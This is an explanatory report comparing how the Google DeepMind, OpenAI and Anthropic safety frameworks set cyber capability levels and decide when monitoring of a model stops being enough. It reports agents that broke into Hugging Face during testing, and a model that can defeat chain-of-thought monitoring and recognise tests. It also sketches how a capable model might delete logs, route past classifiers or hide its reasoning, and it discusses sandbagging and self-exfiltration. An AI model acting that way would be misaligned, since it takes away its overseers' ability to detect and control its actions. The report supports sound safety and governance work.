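# Cyber capability levels and the limits of monitoring in the safety frameworks of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

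## What safety frameworks are and what monitoring means in them

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states which model capabilities call for stronger safeguards and what those safeguards are. Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Anthropic a Responsible Scaling Policy. All three concern frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and severe harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon. One safeguard is monitoring, in which automated systems or people review a model's reasoning, outputs and actions to catch harmful conduct in time to stop it.

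METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first in September of that year. Sixteen companies promised to write one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had one by December 2025. These policies were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow one, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for its signatories to define tiers of risk. OpenAI meets both with a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. When OpenAI (2026) released it on 28 May, it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so that is the document to compare with Google DeepMind's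 and Anthropic's frameworks.

### From a threat scenario to a decision

The developers use different terms for much the same procedure, which begins with a threat scenario, an account of how a model could contribute to severe harm. According to METR, the most common scenarios across the industry are help with biological weapons, cyber attack, and the automation of AI research itself. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that at this stage OpenAI gives a risk full treatment only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Cybersecurity meets these criteria, but "undermining safeguards", OpenAI's name for a model acting against its safeguards, does not yet. It is on a list of research topics for which the company is still developing threat models and tests.

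The developer uses the scenario to set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it must assess the model more closely or strengthen its safeguards. The main thresholds in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are Critical Capability Levels, each of which describes the minimum a model would have to be able to do for the harm to occur. A lower tier, the Tracked Capability Level, covers harm that is significant but not severe. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

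Google next runs what it calls early warning evaluations. It sets an alert threshold slightly below each Critical Capability Level so that a model does not cross the level unnoticed between two rounds of testing. Testers give the model tools and extra computing power because an attacker might do the same. Google does a full assessment before a model's first external release, and does another for later versions only if their abilities have grown enough to change the earlier judgement.

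Such tests can miss some of a model's abilities. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full performance. In February 2026 the company added that ruling out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for AI research was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

When a model crosses a threshold, the developer adds safeguards and estimates how much risk remains, and someone with authority decides whether to accept it. At Google, a governance body decides. For a Critical Capability Level, it must have a safety case to consider, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal staff makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on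 its models, and since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, has been able to ask for outside review of them.

The companies keep considerable discretion over the decision. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve subjective analysis, and it may count in a model's favour that rival models with weaker protection already offer attackers the same help. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first say so publicly and confirm that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique of the 2025 text, found the new structure more sensible than the old one but objected that the passages on safeguards set no level of assurance and so, in the critic's view, commit OpenAI to little.

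### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse occurs when a user intends harm and the model does what the user wants. For example, a criminal who wants to extort money from a hospital might have a model find a flaw in the hospital's remote-access software, write code to exploit it, and encrypt the patient records.

Now suppose an engineer gives an ordinary task to an agent, a model that works through many steps on its own with tools such as a command line. The agent finds something useful for the task on another company's server and breaks in, though nobody asked it to. This is misalignment, in which a model does harm by pursuing something that neither its developer nor its user intended. A real case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during testing.

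The two attacks may need the same skills, but they call for different defences. A developer can train the model to refuse the criminal, check his identity or close his account. None of this helps in the second case, where the user is honest and may well be one of the developer's own staff. Google therefore requires deployment safeguards only for external release when a model reaches a misuse threshold. For misalignment, it also requires them for high-risk internal deployment, which includes letting a model build internal security infrastructure or automate AI research. The way a developer classifies cyber ability thus partly determines whether it must guard against the model when using it internally.

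### What a monitor examines, and when

The agent that breaks into the other company's server leaves several kinds of traces. Its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts, may contain the plan. Its outputs may contain the exploit code, and its actions, meaning the commands it runs and the connections it opens, show the break-in. The chain of thought offers the earliest warning, provided it reflects what the model goes on to do.

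People rarely do the first reading because the volume is too great. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to have a small, cheap model scan everything and pass suspicious material to a stronger one, with human reviewers for the cases that needed judgement. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes a similar, newer system at OpenAI, in which classifiers (models that sort material into harmless and suspect) flag activity and automated investigators then examine the model's reasoning, tool use and actions. The classifiers work on both visible text and activations (the numerical states inside the network), and they sample every token (a word fragment, the unit in which a model reads and writes).

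Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that this monitoring requires about 20% more computing, and it works only where someone has switched it on. In August 2026, OpenAI made it compulsory for its more capable models during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that got into Hugging Face because, its chief scientist said, the company had underestimated what that model could do. The breach is therefore weak evidence about how well a working monitor would have performed.

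Outside evaluators have also begun to check the monitors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and that Apollo Research will examine whether existing safeguards would detect a model that covertly worked against its developer.

The timing of monitoring matters as much as its coverage. Some systems act while the model is still writing. Anthropic, for example, planned classifiers that update a score with each token, so that the company could cut off a dangerous answer partway through. Other systems work asynchronously, reviewing a record of what has already happened. Asynchronous review can be slower and more thorough because no user is waiting for it, but the harmful act may be over by the time it raises an alarm.

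OpenAI's figures give a sense of the gap. The company aims for an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. A second system, Control Room, then carries out the stop. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains the mechanism:

- Each research job receives an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue.
- If a monitor decides to end the job, Control Room marks it as terminated and refuses its further requests.
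- The model produces nothing more after at most 35 seconds, a delay that comes from temporarily stored permissions.
- If Control Room itself fails, it refuses every request until it is working again.

The 35 seconds begin only after the decision to stop. Detection takes longer, and an agent that issues several commands a minute can do a great deal in half an hour. Whether the delay matters depends on the harm, because a developer can restore a damaged test server but cannot recall data that has left the network.

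Not all developers count the same things as "monitoring". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) groups classifiers that block an action with network isolation and the protection of model weights as "blocking interventions", and lists asynchronous monitoring separately. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) also lists blocking safeguards and monitoring separately. A statement that monitoring is not enough may therefore mean that after-the-fact review is too slow or, more seriously, that even a monitor with the power to block an act would fail to detect it.

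### Monitoring beside the other safeguards

Monitoring does not change the model's abilities or inclinations. Training aims to change the inclinations by rewarding the model for refusing criminal requests and penalising it for deception or attempts to get round restrictions. If training worked perfectly, a monitor would have nothing to find, but developers cannot yet verify that it has worked, so they use monitoring partly as a check on it.

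Access restrictions limit who can use a capability or what the model itself can access. A company can help prevent misuse by releasing its strongest cyber functions only to vetted security firms. It can also withhold passwords and permissions from an agent, which can help prevent harm from both misuse and misalignment.

Isolation places the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with little or no connection to other networks. Its great advantage over monitoring is that it does not depend on anyone recognising bad conduct. But sandboxes are software and can have flaws. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that it could not rely on sandboxes alone, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the company's November statement, and it now surrounds frontier training with several layers of isolation and no live internet. Isolation also has to be lifted for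 the model to be useful. Once OpenAI's staff use a model at work, they can give it access to the internet, internal messages and code, and at that stage the company relies more on alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and weight security protects them from theft. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on other machines and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor that use. Google notes that weight security also protects against a model exfiltrating itself, which means copying its own weights to a place outside the developer's control.

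### When the monitored model is good at breaking into systems

A monitor is software that runs on servers, draws on logs, and relies on passwords and network rules. A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems may have the skill to delete the log entries, route its traffic past the classifier, or take over the account that can switch the monitor off. To do any of this, it would also need to find out how the developer is monitoring it and have some tendency to act on that knowledge. A high score for cyber attack is evidence that a model has at least the skill.

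The frameworks largely treat that evidence separately from oversight. Google lists cyber attack under misuse, and the ability to get around oversight under machine-learning research and misalignment. OpenAI tracks cybersecurity as an established category and lists undermining safeguards as a research topic. The separation is already less strict in practice. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the September 2026 account of the first model it placed at its Critical cyber level, covers alignment and monitoring as well as abuse by users. The questions for the comparison are therefore whether a finding of strong cyber ability leads to safeguards against the model itself in each framework, and at what point each developer judges that monitoring the model is no longer enough.

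OpenAI has since given more weight to monitoring. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December, describes a proposal by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, for shared limits on the capability of AI systems. To pass the first limit, a developer would have to meet criteria centred on how well it can monitor its models. The company's stated reason is its finding that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

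### The versions in force

The frameworks change quickly. Anthropic went from version 3.0 to 3.3 between February and May 2026. Google has committed to reviewing its framework at least once a year and has issued four versions since May 2024. The latest merged a formerly exploratory section on misalignment with the one on AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest of the three current texts. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, but OpenAI still applied the 2025 thresholds to Astra on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September, the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices. It does not appear to have published a third version by the start of December.

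| Developer | Framework | Latest version found | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 (rewrite announced 18 August 2026) | 15 April 2025 |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.3 | 26 May 2026 |

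## Google DeepMind: a capability level beyond which monitoring was not enough

Google DeepMind is the only one of the three developers to have defined a separate capability level for the point at which monitoring fails. Google added the level to its Frontier Safety Framework in version 2.0 (February 2025) and removed it in version 3.1 (April 2026). It explained in some detail how the level would work, but its change log gives no reason for the removal.

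### Two levels of instrumental reasoning

Version 1.0 of the framework had a general category for autonomous models. Google removed it in version 2.0 and noted that most of the advanced risk now belonged in a new section on "deceptive alignment", the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control. Google did not say how likely this was, but it wanted to prepare for the possibility, so it asked which capabilities a model would need to do this.

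Its answer was instrumental reasoning, which is working out the intermediate steps that serve a goal. Enough of it gives a model two more specific abilities. Situational awareness is the "ability to work out and use relevant details of its deployment setting", and stealth is the "ability to circumvent basic oversight mechanisms". Google then set two Critical Capability Levels:

| Level | Definition in version 2.0 | Mitigation |
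|---|---|---|
| Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 | The model has enough situational awareness and stealth that, "absent additional mitigations, we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" | An automated monitor that looks for illicit instrumental reasoning in the chain of thought, for high-stakes deployments with a significant risk of the model undermining control |
| Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 | The model has so much of both that, even with a monitor on its relevant outputs, including its working notes, "we cannot detect or rule out the risk" of the same outcome | None yet; Google was researching approaches |

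Suppose Google has an agent maintain internal software. Below level 1, the agent cannot work out which of its actions are recorded, or cannot use that knowledge, so ordinary logs and code review are enough. At level 1, it could find a server that nobody watches and open a hidden account there, so control might fail without monitoring. But it would have to think the plan through in its chain of thought, where a monitor could read it. At level 2, it could form and carry out the plan without leaving a recognisable trace in anything the monitor reads, so control might fail even with monitoring.

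Google connected the levels to two arguments that a developer can make in a safety case. Below level 1, the developer can argue that the model is incapable of substantially undermining human control. Above level 1, the developer has to argue that its automated monitoring would catch malicious behaviour, and support this with a control evaluation, in which testers try to get harmful conduct past the safeguards. Once neither argument holds, the model counts as level 2. The developer also has to show in the safety case that deployment would be safe "even if the model were trying to meaningfully undermine human control", so a record of good behaviour cannot make up for a weak monitor.

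Under this rule, level 2 depends on the monitor as well as the model. A developer could bring a model back below the level by improving the monitor. If a new model did more of its reasoning inside the network and less in text, the monitor would have less to read, and the model might reach level 2 without being any better at planning. The wording also places the burden of proof on the developer, because a model reaches level 2 unless the developer can show that the model cannot escape the monitor.

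Google had no safeguard for level 2, and it listed an approach "beyond automated monitoring" among the subjects for future work. More generally, Google wrote that if readily available mitigations might not suffice for a model, its response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". An optional pause was therefore the only concrete consequence in the framework for a model at level 2.

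### Version 3.0 makes the levels illustrative

Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 3.0 in September, describing it as its most comprehensive approach yet and saying it drew on lessons from applying earlier versions. It kept both instrumental reasoning levels, with nearly the same definitions, but removed most of the provisions that gave them force.

In February, Google called an automated monitor on the model's explicit reasoning "an effective mitigation" at level 1. In September, Google called it "one possible mitigation", which it might apply in high-stakes internal deployments. Google also removed the passage on safety cases and control evaluations, which contained the test for deciding whether a model had reached level 2, and the sentence about putting deployment or development on hold.

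Google had described the section as exploratory from the start. It now added that the levels were "intended for illustration only" and attached no risk acceptance criteria to them, which are the conditions under which it considers a model's risk low enough to continue developing or deploying it. Google also continued to leave misalignment off its list of domains with identified severe risks, because its approach to misalignment was exploratory. Between September 2025 and April 2026, the framework would not have obliged Google to act if a model had met the description of level 2.

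In February, Google treated models that accelerate AI research as a misuse risk. In version 3.0 of the framework, it moved them to a section of their own and said that such abilities may also indicate a greater ability to undermine human control. The next version builds on that link.

### Version 3.1 has one lower level

In April 2026, Google replaced the two levels with a single Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level, leaving no level that describes a model monitoring cannot contain. The new level's definition is the same as that of Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, except that the model must be able to "discover" the relevant details of its deployment, where earlier versions used "work out".

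Google moved the description to the lower tier, so it now represents a risk of significant harm rather than severe harm. Google explains in general terms that this tier captures risks that may appear at a lower level of capability than the critical ones. The change log lists the merger of the misalignment and AI research sections and a mitigation and acceptance process for the new level, but not the removal of level 2.

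Two research thresholds now mark the point at which misalignment may cause severe harm. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Google requires a safety case at both levels, which would have to address how well the monitoring works. But neither threshold is a substitute for Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, because both measure research output. A model might learn to hide from its monitor long before it could replace a research team, or it might replace the team while its reasoning was still fully readable.

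When a model reaches the Stealth and Situational Awareness level, the process runs as follows:

- Google carries out periodic assessments of the misalignment risk that remains. These may consider the model's inclinations and abilities and the company's defences, and they include high-risk internal use.
- If the risk from internal use would be unacceptable without more safeguards, Google adds them. Its example is chain-of-thought monitoring on high-risk deployments.
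- A governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before any external release or high-risk internal deployment. Further development of the model does not depend on this decision.

Google had named monitoring as the mitigation for a model at Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. It now promises monitoring only if an assessment finds that the risk would otherwise be too high.

The governance body can accept the risk if it concludes either that the safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of significant harm or that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" it would need to cause such harm. It does not require a safety case. Google also does not recommend a specific level of security for the model's weights, as long as it judges the existing protection adequate.

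Accepting a model because of its propensities reverses the approach of version 2.0, which required the developer to assume that the model was hostile. The change is arguably reasonable, because many capable models may have no inclination to undermine anyone, and a company that ignored evidence of this would spend heavily guarding against harmless systems. However, a model reaches this level partly because it can discover facts about its own situation, and such a model may also notice when it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Evidence of good propensities is therefore least reliable for the models where Google would need it most.

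Google's full capability assessment may come too late for some of the duties at this level. Google promises the assessment before a model's first external release, but those duties concern internal use, which usually starts earlier. Google also says it runs its risk process on various versions of a model during development, "as appropriate", but that does not commit it to testing a model for stealth before employees let it build security infrastructure.

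### Cyber uplift level 1

Google's treatment of cyber attacks also changed over the three versions. Version 2.0 had two critical levels for them, both under misuse. Cyber autonomy level 1 described a model that could drastically reduce the cost of complete attacks on organisations with limited security, for example by automating them from start to finish. Cyber uplift level 1 described a model that could cut the overall cost or resources needed for high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more, compared with the AI technology of 2024. Examples of such attacks were disrupting the key systems of a well-defended organisation and causing large-scale effects on national infrastructure.

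Google removed the autonomy level in version 3.0 without giving a reason, and did not restore it in version 3.1. It also rewrote the uplift level. A model now reaches that level if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to add to the expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. This definition is closer to what Google wants to prevent, but it is harder for an outsider to apply. Researchers can at least try to measure a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack, whereas expected harm also depends on who the attackers are, what they would attack and how well the victims would defend themselves.

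The autonomy level that Google removed was its only cyber threshold that referred to a model carrying out an entire attack by itself, which is what a misaligned agent would have to do. The uplift level measures how much a model helps an attacker. An automated attack can still count as uplift, because a criminal who only has to choose a target has received a great deal of help. But no separate threshold now covers a model's ability to act without such a person, and the safeguards Google requires at the uplift level apply to external release.

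The recommended protection for the model's weights has become stricter. Google uses a scale from RAND, an American research institute, that grades security by the kind of attacker it should withstand. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 recommended level 2 for models at Cyber uplift level 1. In version 3.1, Google raised this to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. The extra measures may include:

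- background checks on staff with sensitive access, and a team dedicated to insider risk
- a review of training data for signs of tampering
- sandboxes for processing untrusted inputs
- simulated attacks by well-resourced adversaries, and incident response around the clock

Google accepts that governments might want to steal a model with strong cyber abilities. It still recommends no more than security level 2+, because it expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the damage from a theft and thinks higher security would hinder innovation too much. For the two research thresholds, it recommends levels 3 and 4.

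Most of the insider measures are meant for people. A separate June 2026 plan for securing AI agents applies the same thinking to the agents themselves (Rowe, 2026, *New Google Framework Dubs AI Agents as 'Potential Insider Threats'*).

### How Google assessed the Gemini models

The AI Agent Index, a public database of AI agents hosted at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, records that Google found Gemini 2.5 Pro below both instrumental reasoning levels. The model had also not reached the cyber thresholds for autonomy or uplift.

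Later results on cyber attack were closer to the threshold. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists an assessment in which a model was below both of the old cyber levels but had crossed the alert threshold for uplift. The model card reproduced in ConductAtlas's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. The definition no longer mentioned the cost of an attack, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* explains that the company's modelling of cyber risk focuses on how far the model, as part of a larger AI system, could make high-impact attacks cheaper.

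Gemini 4 Argon was a larger step. On 30 September 2026, Google announced that it would withhold the model from the public for the time being (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). For about two weeks, only members of its Fairwind Program for trusted partners could use the model. Google then released it generally, with a 217-page safety report.

*Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi's newsletter review of that report, quotes Google's main finding. Google could not rule out that Argon, without mitigations, was approaching Cyber uplift level 1. It also could not rule out that the model was approaching the Stealth and Situational Awareness level or a critical level for help with biological weapons.

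This wording is weaker than a finding that Argon had reached any of the levels. For stealth, it is hedged twice, because a model reaches that level when Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. Google nevertheless did much of what its framework sets out for that level. It built a platform for monitoring agents and responding to alerts, and it assessed the overall risk of losing control of its models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a separate assessment of the model's alignment, which is the kind of evidence Google would need to accept a model on the basis of its propensities. The report also found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although Google has automated some parts of the work. That suggests Argon was still below the research thresholds, at which a safety case on misalignment would be compulsory.

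The monitoring covers the agent's chain of thought and actions, and it alerts a dedicated response team. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian news report on the general release, describes the tool as working in real time and able to block a violation before it happens. According to Zvi, Google considers chain-of-thought monitoring one of its most effective techniques and avoids training on the monitors' output. Such training might teach a model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning while continuing to act on them.

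Zvi also reports that Argon's chain of thought is readable by default, but that the model can often defeat monitoring when it has a motive to, with some loss of performance on hard tasks. This bears directly on the abandoned level, because under version 2.0 Google would have had to decide whether a monitor with this weakness could still pass a control evaluation. The answer is not obvious, since the monitor might still catch the most dangerous plans if Argon has to reason openly to do anything difficult. Under version 3.1, the result is one of several considerations in assessing the remaining risk. Zvi adds that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models did. He finds evidence both for and against the idea that this distorted the results, and that uncertainty weakens any argument based on the model's good behaviour.

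About two weeks after Argon's general release, Google announced a stronger successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, and gave it first to a small group of cybersecurity experts. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports that Carbon scored 71% on CWE-bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, against 68% for Argon. The article includes little from Google about new safeguards, since Carbon builds on Argon's, including chain-of-thought monitoring. When releases are this close together, it matters a lot how strictly Google applies its rule for reassessing later versions of a model.

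### Whether to fix the limit in advance

The case for an explicit level is that it settles a hard question before the company has a reason to want a particular answer. For example, a new model might be ready for release even though its monitor missed one in five deliberate attempts to get past it in testing. Without a threshold, managers could ask whether all the safeguards together still left an acceptable risk, and with a release at stake they would be inclined to think so. Under the rule in version 2.0, they would first have to say whether monitoring had passed its control evaluation. If it had not, the model would be at level 2, whatever else they believed. Outside evaluators could examine the same result and challenge the managers' answer.

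Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 also rightly measured whether the monitor worked against the model in question. By leaving the mitigation blank, Google publicly admitted that it did not know what should come after monitoring. This is useful to researchers and regulators because it shows them where work is missing.

Google's record is a reason not to rely heavily on an explicit limit. The company made level 2 illustrative after seven months and removed it seven months later, before it could constrain a decision. Within another six months, Google had released Argon, a model that it could not rule out was approaching the lower level. There is no public evidence that Google removed level 2 with a forthcoming model in mind. By April 2026, the level had neither a mitigation nor a test, and whoever revised the framework may have removed it because they considered it unfinished. Either way, an explicit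 level protects people only while the developer that wrote it chooses to keep it.

A defender of version 3.1 can reply that the new tier applies earlier and imposes real duties. Version 3.0 required nothing when a model reached either instrumental reasoning level. Now Google must reassess the risk periodically and obtain approval before high-risk internal use. These duties apply while the expected harm is still below severe. Argon lends some support to this view, since Google built its monitoring platform and carried out a broad assessment when the model was, at most, near the level. Regular assessment could also reveal a failing monitor without a special threshold for it. Google lists the chance that a model will circumvent, deactivate or subvert its safeguards among the factors it may take into account.

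The reply defends the lower tier well, but it does not explain why Google had to remove the higher one. In the same revision, Google added a Tracked Capability Level for biological and similar weapons and kept the critical level above it. It could have done the same for stealth by keeping level 2 as the upper threshold. Now, a model that gets past its monitor more and more often stays at the same level, and at each assessment Google can accept the risk again because of its other safeguards or the model's apparent good character.

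Zvi thinks all three companies increasingly run a range of tests and then make an overall judgement. In his view, this can work at a company that has a strong safety culture and keeps to the spirit of its rules, but fails completely at one that doesn't. The decisions so far have seemed reasonable to him, though he complains that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

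## OpenAI: cyber levels with set duties, and monitoring as one safeguard among several

OpenAI makes firmer commitments than Google about models that are strong at cyber attack, but weaker ones about models that evade oversight. Its Preparedness Framework sets fixed duties for each cyber level, and some of these duties protect against the model itself as well as against criminals who use it. The framework has no level for a model that monitoring cannot contain. OpenAI treats monitoring as one of several safeguards and judges whether together they are enough.

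The levels and duties still come from version 2 (April 2025) because the rewrite has apparently not appeared. OpenAI announced it in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), where it promised to bring monitoring, alignment and security measures together across training and deployment. So far, the company has described its newer practices only in separate posts.

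### The High and Critical cyber levels

Both levels concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | It removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It may do this by carrying out whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" automatically, or by finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" in the same way | Apply security controls at the High standard; apply safeguards against misuse for external deployment; apply safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment; contribute to policies and tools for cyber defence |
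| Critical | Equipped with tools, it can find and develop working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", with no human involved. Alternatively, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

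A zero-day exploit attacks software through a flaw its maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. A hardened system has extra security measures. A High model might run familiar extortion attacks against hundreds of ordinary companies at once. A Critical model might find an unknown flaw in a power grid's control software and exploit it after receiving a one-sentence instruction.

The levels also differ in when the duties begin. OpenAI must protect a High model with security controls during development, but it does not need safeguards against misalignment until large-scale internal deployment, a phrase it does not define. For a Critical model, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Training and testing give a model tools and let it run code, so a model that can break into well-defended systems could do so long before release. OpenAI's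 agents broke into Hugging Face during testing.

OpenAI also says that strong cyber ability calls for protection against the model itself, because a model that can act on its own for long periods and get past sandboxes or monitoring services could compromise the company's ability "to track and mitigate all other risks". The reference to acting alone for long periods later led to a dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

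No other High level has this consequence. A model that reaches High in biology needs safeguards against misuse, and one that reaches High in AI self-improvement needs only security controls. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the same observation about cybersecurity. It comments favourably on the new attention to misalignment during internal deployment but calls the proposed safeguards inadequate.

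To decide whether a model has reached a level, OpenAI first runs automated tests with threshold scores set in advance. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask experts to investigate further. The group bases its judgement on all the evidence rather than on scores alone. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the group, but the board of directors can reverse the decision.

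### Undermining Safeguards and the other research categories

OpenAI places the ability to evade oversight among its research categories, which are capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for full tracking. Some of them might cause no harm directly. They matter because they could weaken the safeguards on which OpenAI relies for everything else. Version 2 has five research categories, four of which bear on control of the model:

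| Category | Definition | Potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining Safeguards | The "ability and propensity for the model to act to undermine safeguards placed on it", for example by deceiving people, colluding with the models that oversee it, or planting weaknesses in the safeguards' code | If the model is High or Critical in a tracked category, the case for its safeguards must be robust to the ability or propensity that testers found |
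| Long-range Autonomy | The ability to carry out a long series of actions, without human direction, that amounts to a High-level threat such as a cyber attack | If the model is High or Critical in a tracked category, OpenAI requires a safeguards report on misalignment |
| Sandbagging | The ability and propensity to perform so differently in tests than in real conditions that the tests lose their validity | OpenAI uses test methods that overcome the problem, or assumes a cautious upper bound on the model's ability |
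| Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | The ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, gain resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm | OpenAI makes this a tracked category |

The fifth category covers nuclear and radiological weapons.

Apart from these responses, OpenAI promises only to research each category further and, where feasible, to publish summaries of its findings. Because Undermining Safeguards has no High or Critical level, no finding in this category by itself obliges OpenAI to stop training or delay a release.

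In the first version of its framework, OpenAI tracked a single category called Model Autonomy, which it split into three in version 2. It continued to track AI self-improvement but moved Long-range Autonomy and Autonomous Replication and Adaptation to the research list, because it thought their threat models were not mature enough for the scrutiny that tracked categories receive. Google dropped its own general autonomy category in the same period.

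The response listed for Undermining Safeguards may still impose a requirement on OpenAI when a model is rated High in cybersecurity. If testers found that such a model could persuade the AI system overseeing it to ignore certain commands, OpenAI would have to show that its safeguards work despite this. It could repair the monitor, or stop relying on it and remove the model's access to anything the model could damage. The response is therefore the closest the Preparedness Framework comes to a monitoring-insufficiency provision, meaning a clause that states or implies when monitoring alone no longer keeps risk acceptable.

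But the implication is weak, because OpenAI lists the measure as a "potential" response and sets no standard for robustness. The response also depends on a High or Critical rating in another area, so a model that is very good at deceiving its overseers but only moderately skilled in cyber attack, biology and AI research would not trigger it.

### Five arguments about a misaligned model

An appendix to the framework contains the arguments OpenAI might use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. It must identify all the plausible known ways in which the harm could occur, and answer each one with at least one of these claims:

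- Lack of autonomous capability: the model cannot carry out the harmful task on its own.
- Value alignment: the model applies human values in new situations without instructions, and testers have found sufficiently few signs of deception or scheming.
- Instruction alignment: the model understands and follows even vague instructions, and those instructions rule out the harm.
- Reliable and robust system oversight: people and AI systems detect harmful actions, or attempts to subvert safeguards, and prevent them.
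- System architecture: the model lacks the access, permissions or persistence it would need to do the harm.

Monitoring belongs to the fourth claim, which OpenAI does not have to make. It could argue instead that a model is safe because its values are good or because it has no internet connection. It could also rely on monitoring alone for a particular danger. Version 2.0 of Google's framework was stricter because a model above the first instrumental reasoning level needed a monitor that would work even if the model were hostile. OpenAI's second claim resembles Google's later rule, which lets a governance body accept a model based on its propensities.

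OpenAI describes what would count as good evidence for the oversight claim. Testers could train an agent to be as adversarial as possible, or play the part of one themselves, and check whether the monitors catch a large share of the harmful conduct. When a monitor raises an alarm, it should either block the action or alert someone who has reliably shown in trials that they can understand the warning and act before significant harm occurs. The model's actions should go into a log that nobody can edit, and its written reasoning should faithfully reflect what it is doing. OpenAI could turn these sensible tests into a threshold by naming the share of attacks a monitor must catch, but it has not done so, and it describes the whole appendix as illustrative.

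Several of the claims become harder to defend as cyber ability grows. A model that can complete a novel attack from a high-level goal plainly has autonomous capability, so OpenAI can no longer make the first claim about that danger. The architecture claim also weakens, because the model may be able to break the sandbox or obtain permissions that its developer withheld. OpenAI suggests testing for this with a "canary evaluation", in which the model attacks simpler, more vulnerable copies of the company's security controls. If it cannot defeat the copies, the real controls are probably safe. A Critical model is likely to defeat them, which leaves OpenAI more dependent on alignment and oversight. The appendix gives examples only for models at the High level, so it does not show how strong the alignment and oversight claims must be at Critical.

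### The tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI uses another set of levels in the Frontier Governance Framework, the document it wrote in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law. That document covers less extreme events than the Preparedness Framework. It concerns harms such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI gives cyber offence and loss of control three tiers each:

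| Tier | Cyber offence | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model offers no more help than public resources, or gives material technical help with known methods of attack | The model reliably completes complex tasks below expert level. It shows basic situational awareness when testers draw it out, and deceives only in narrow scenarios with heavy prompting |
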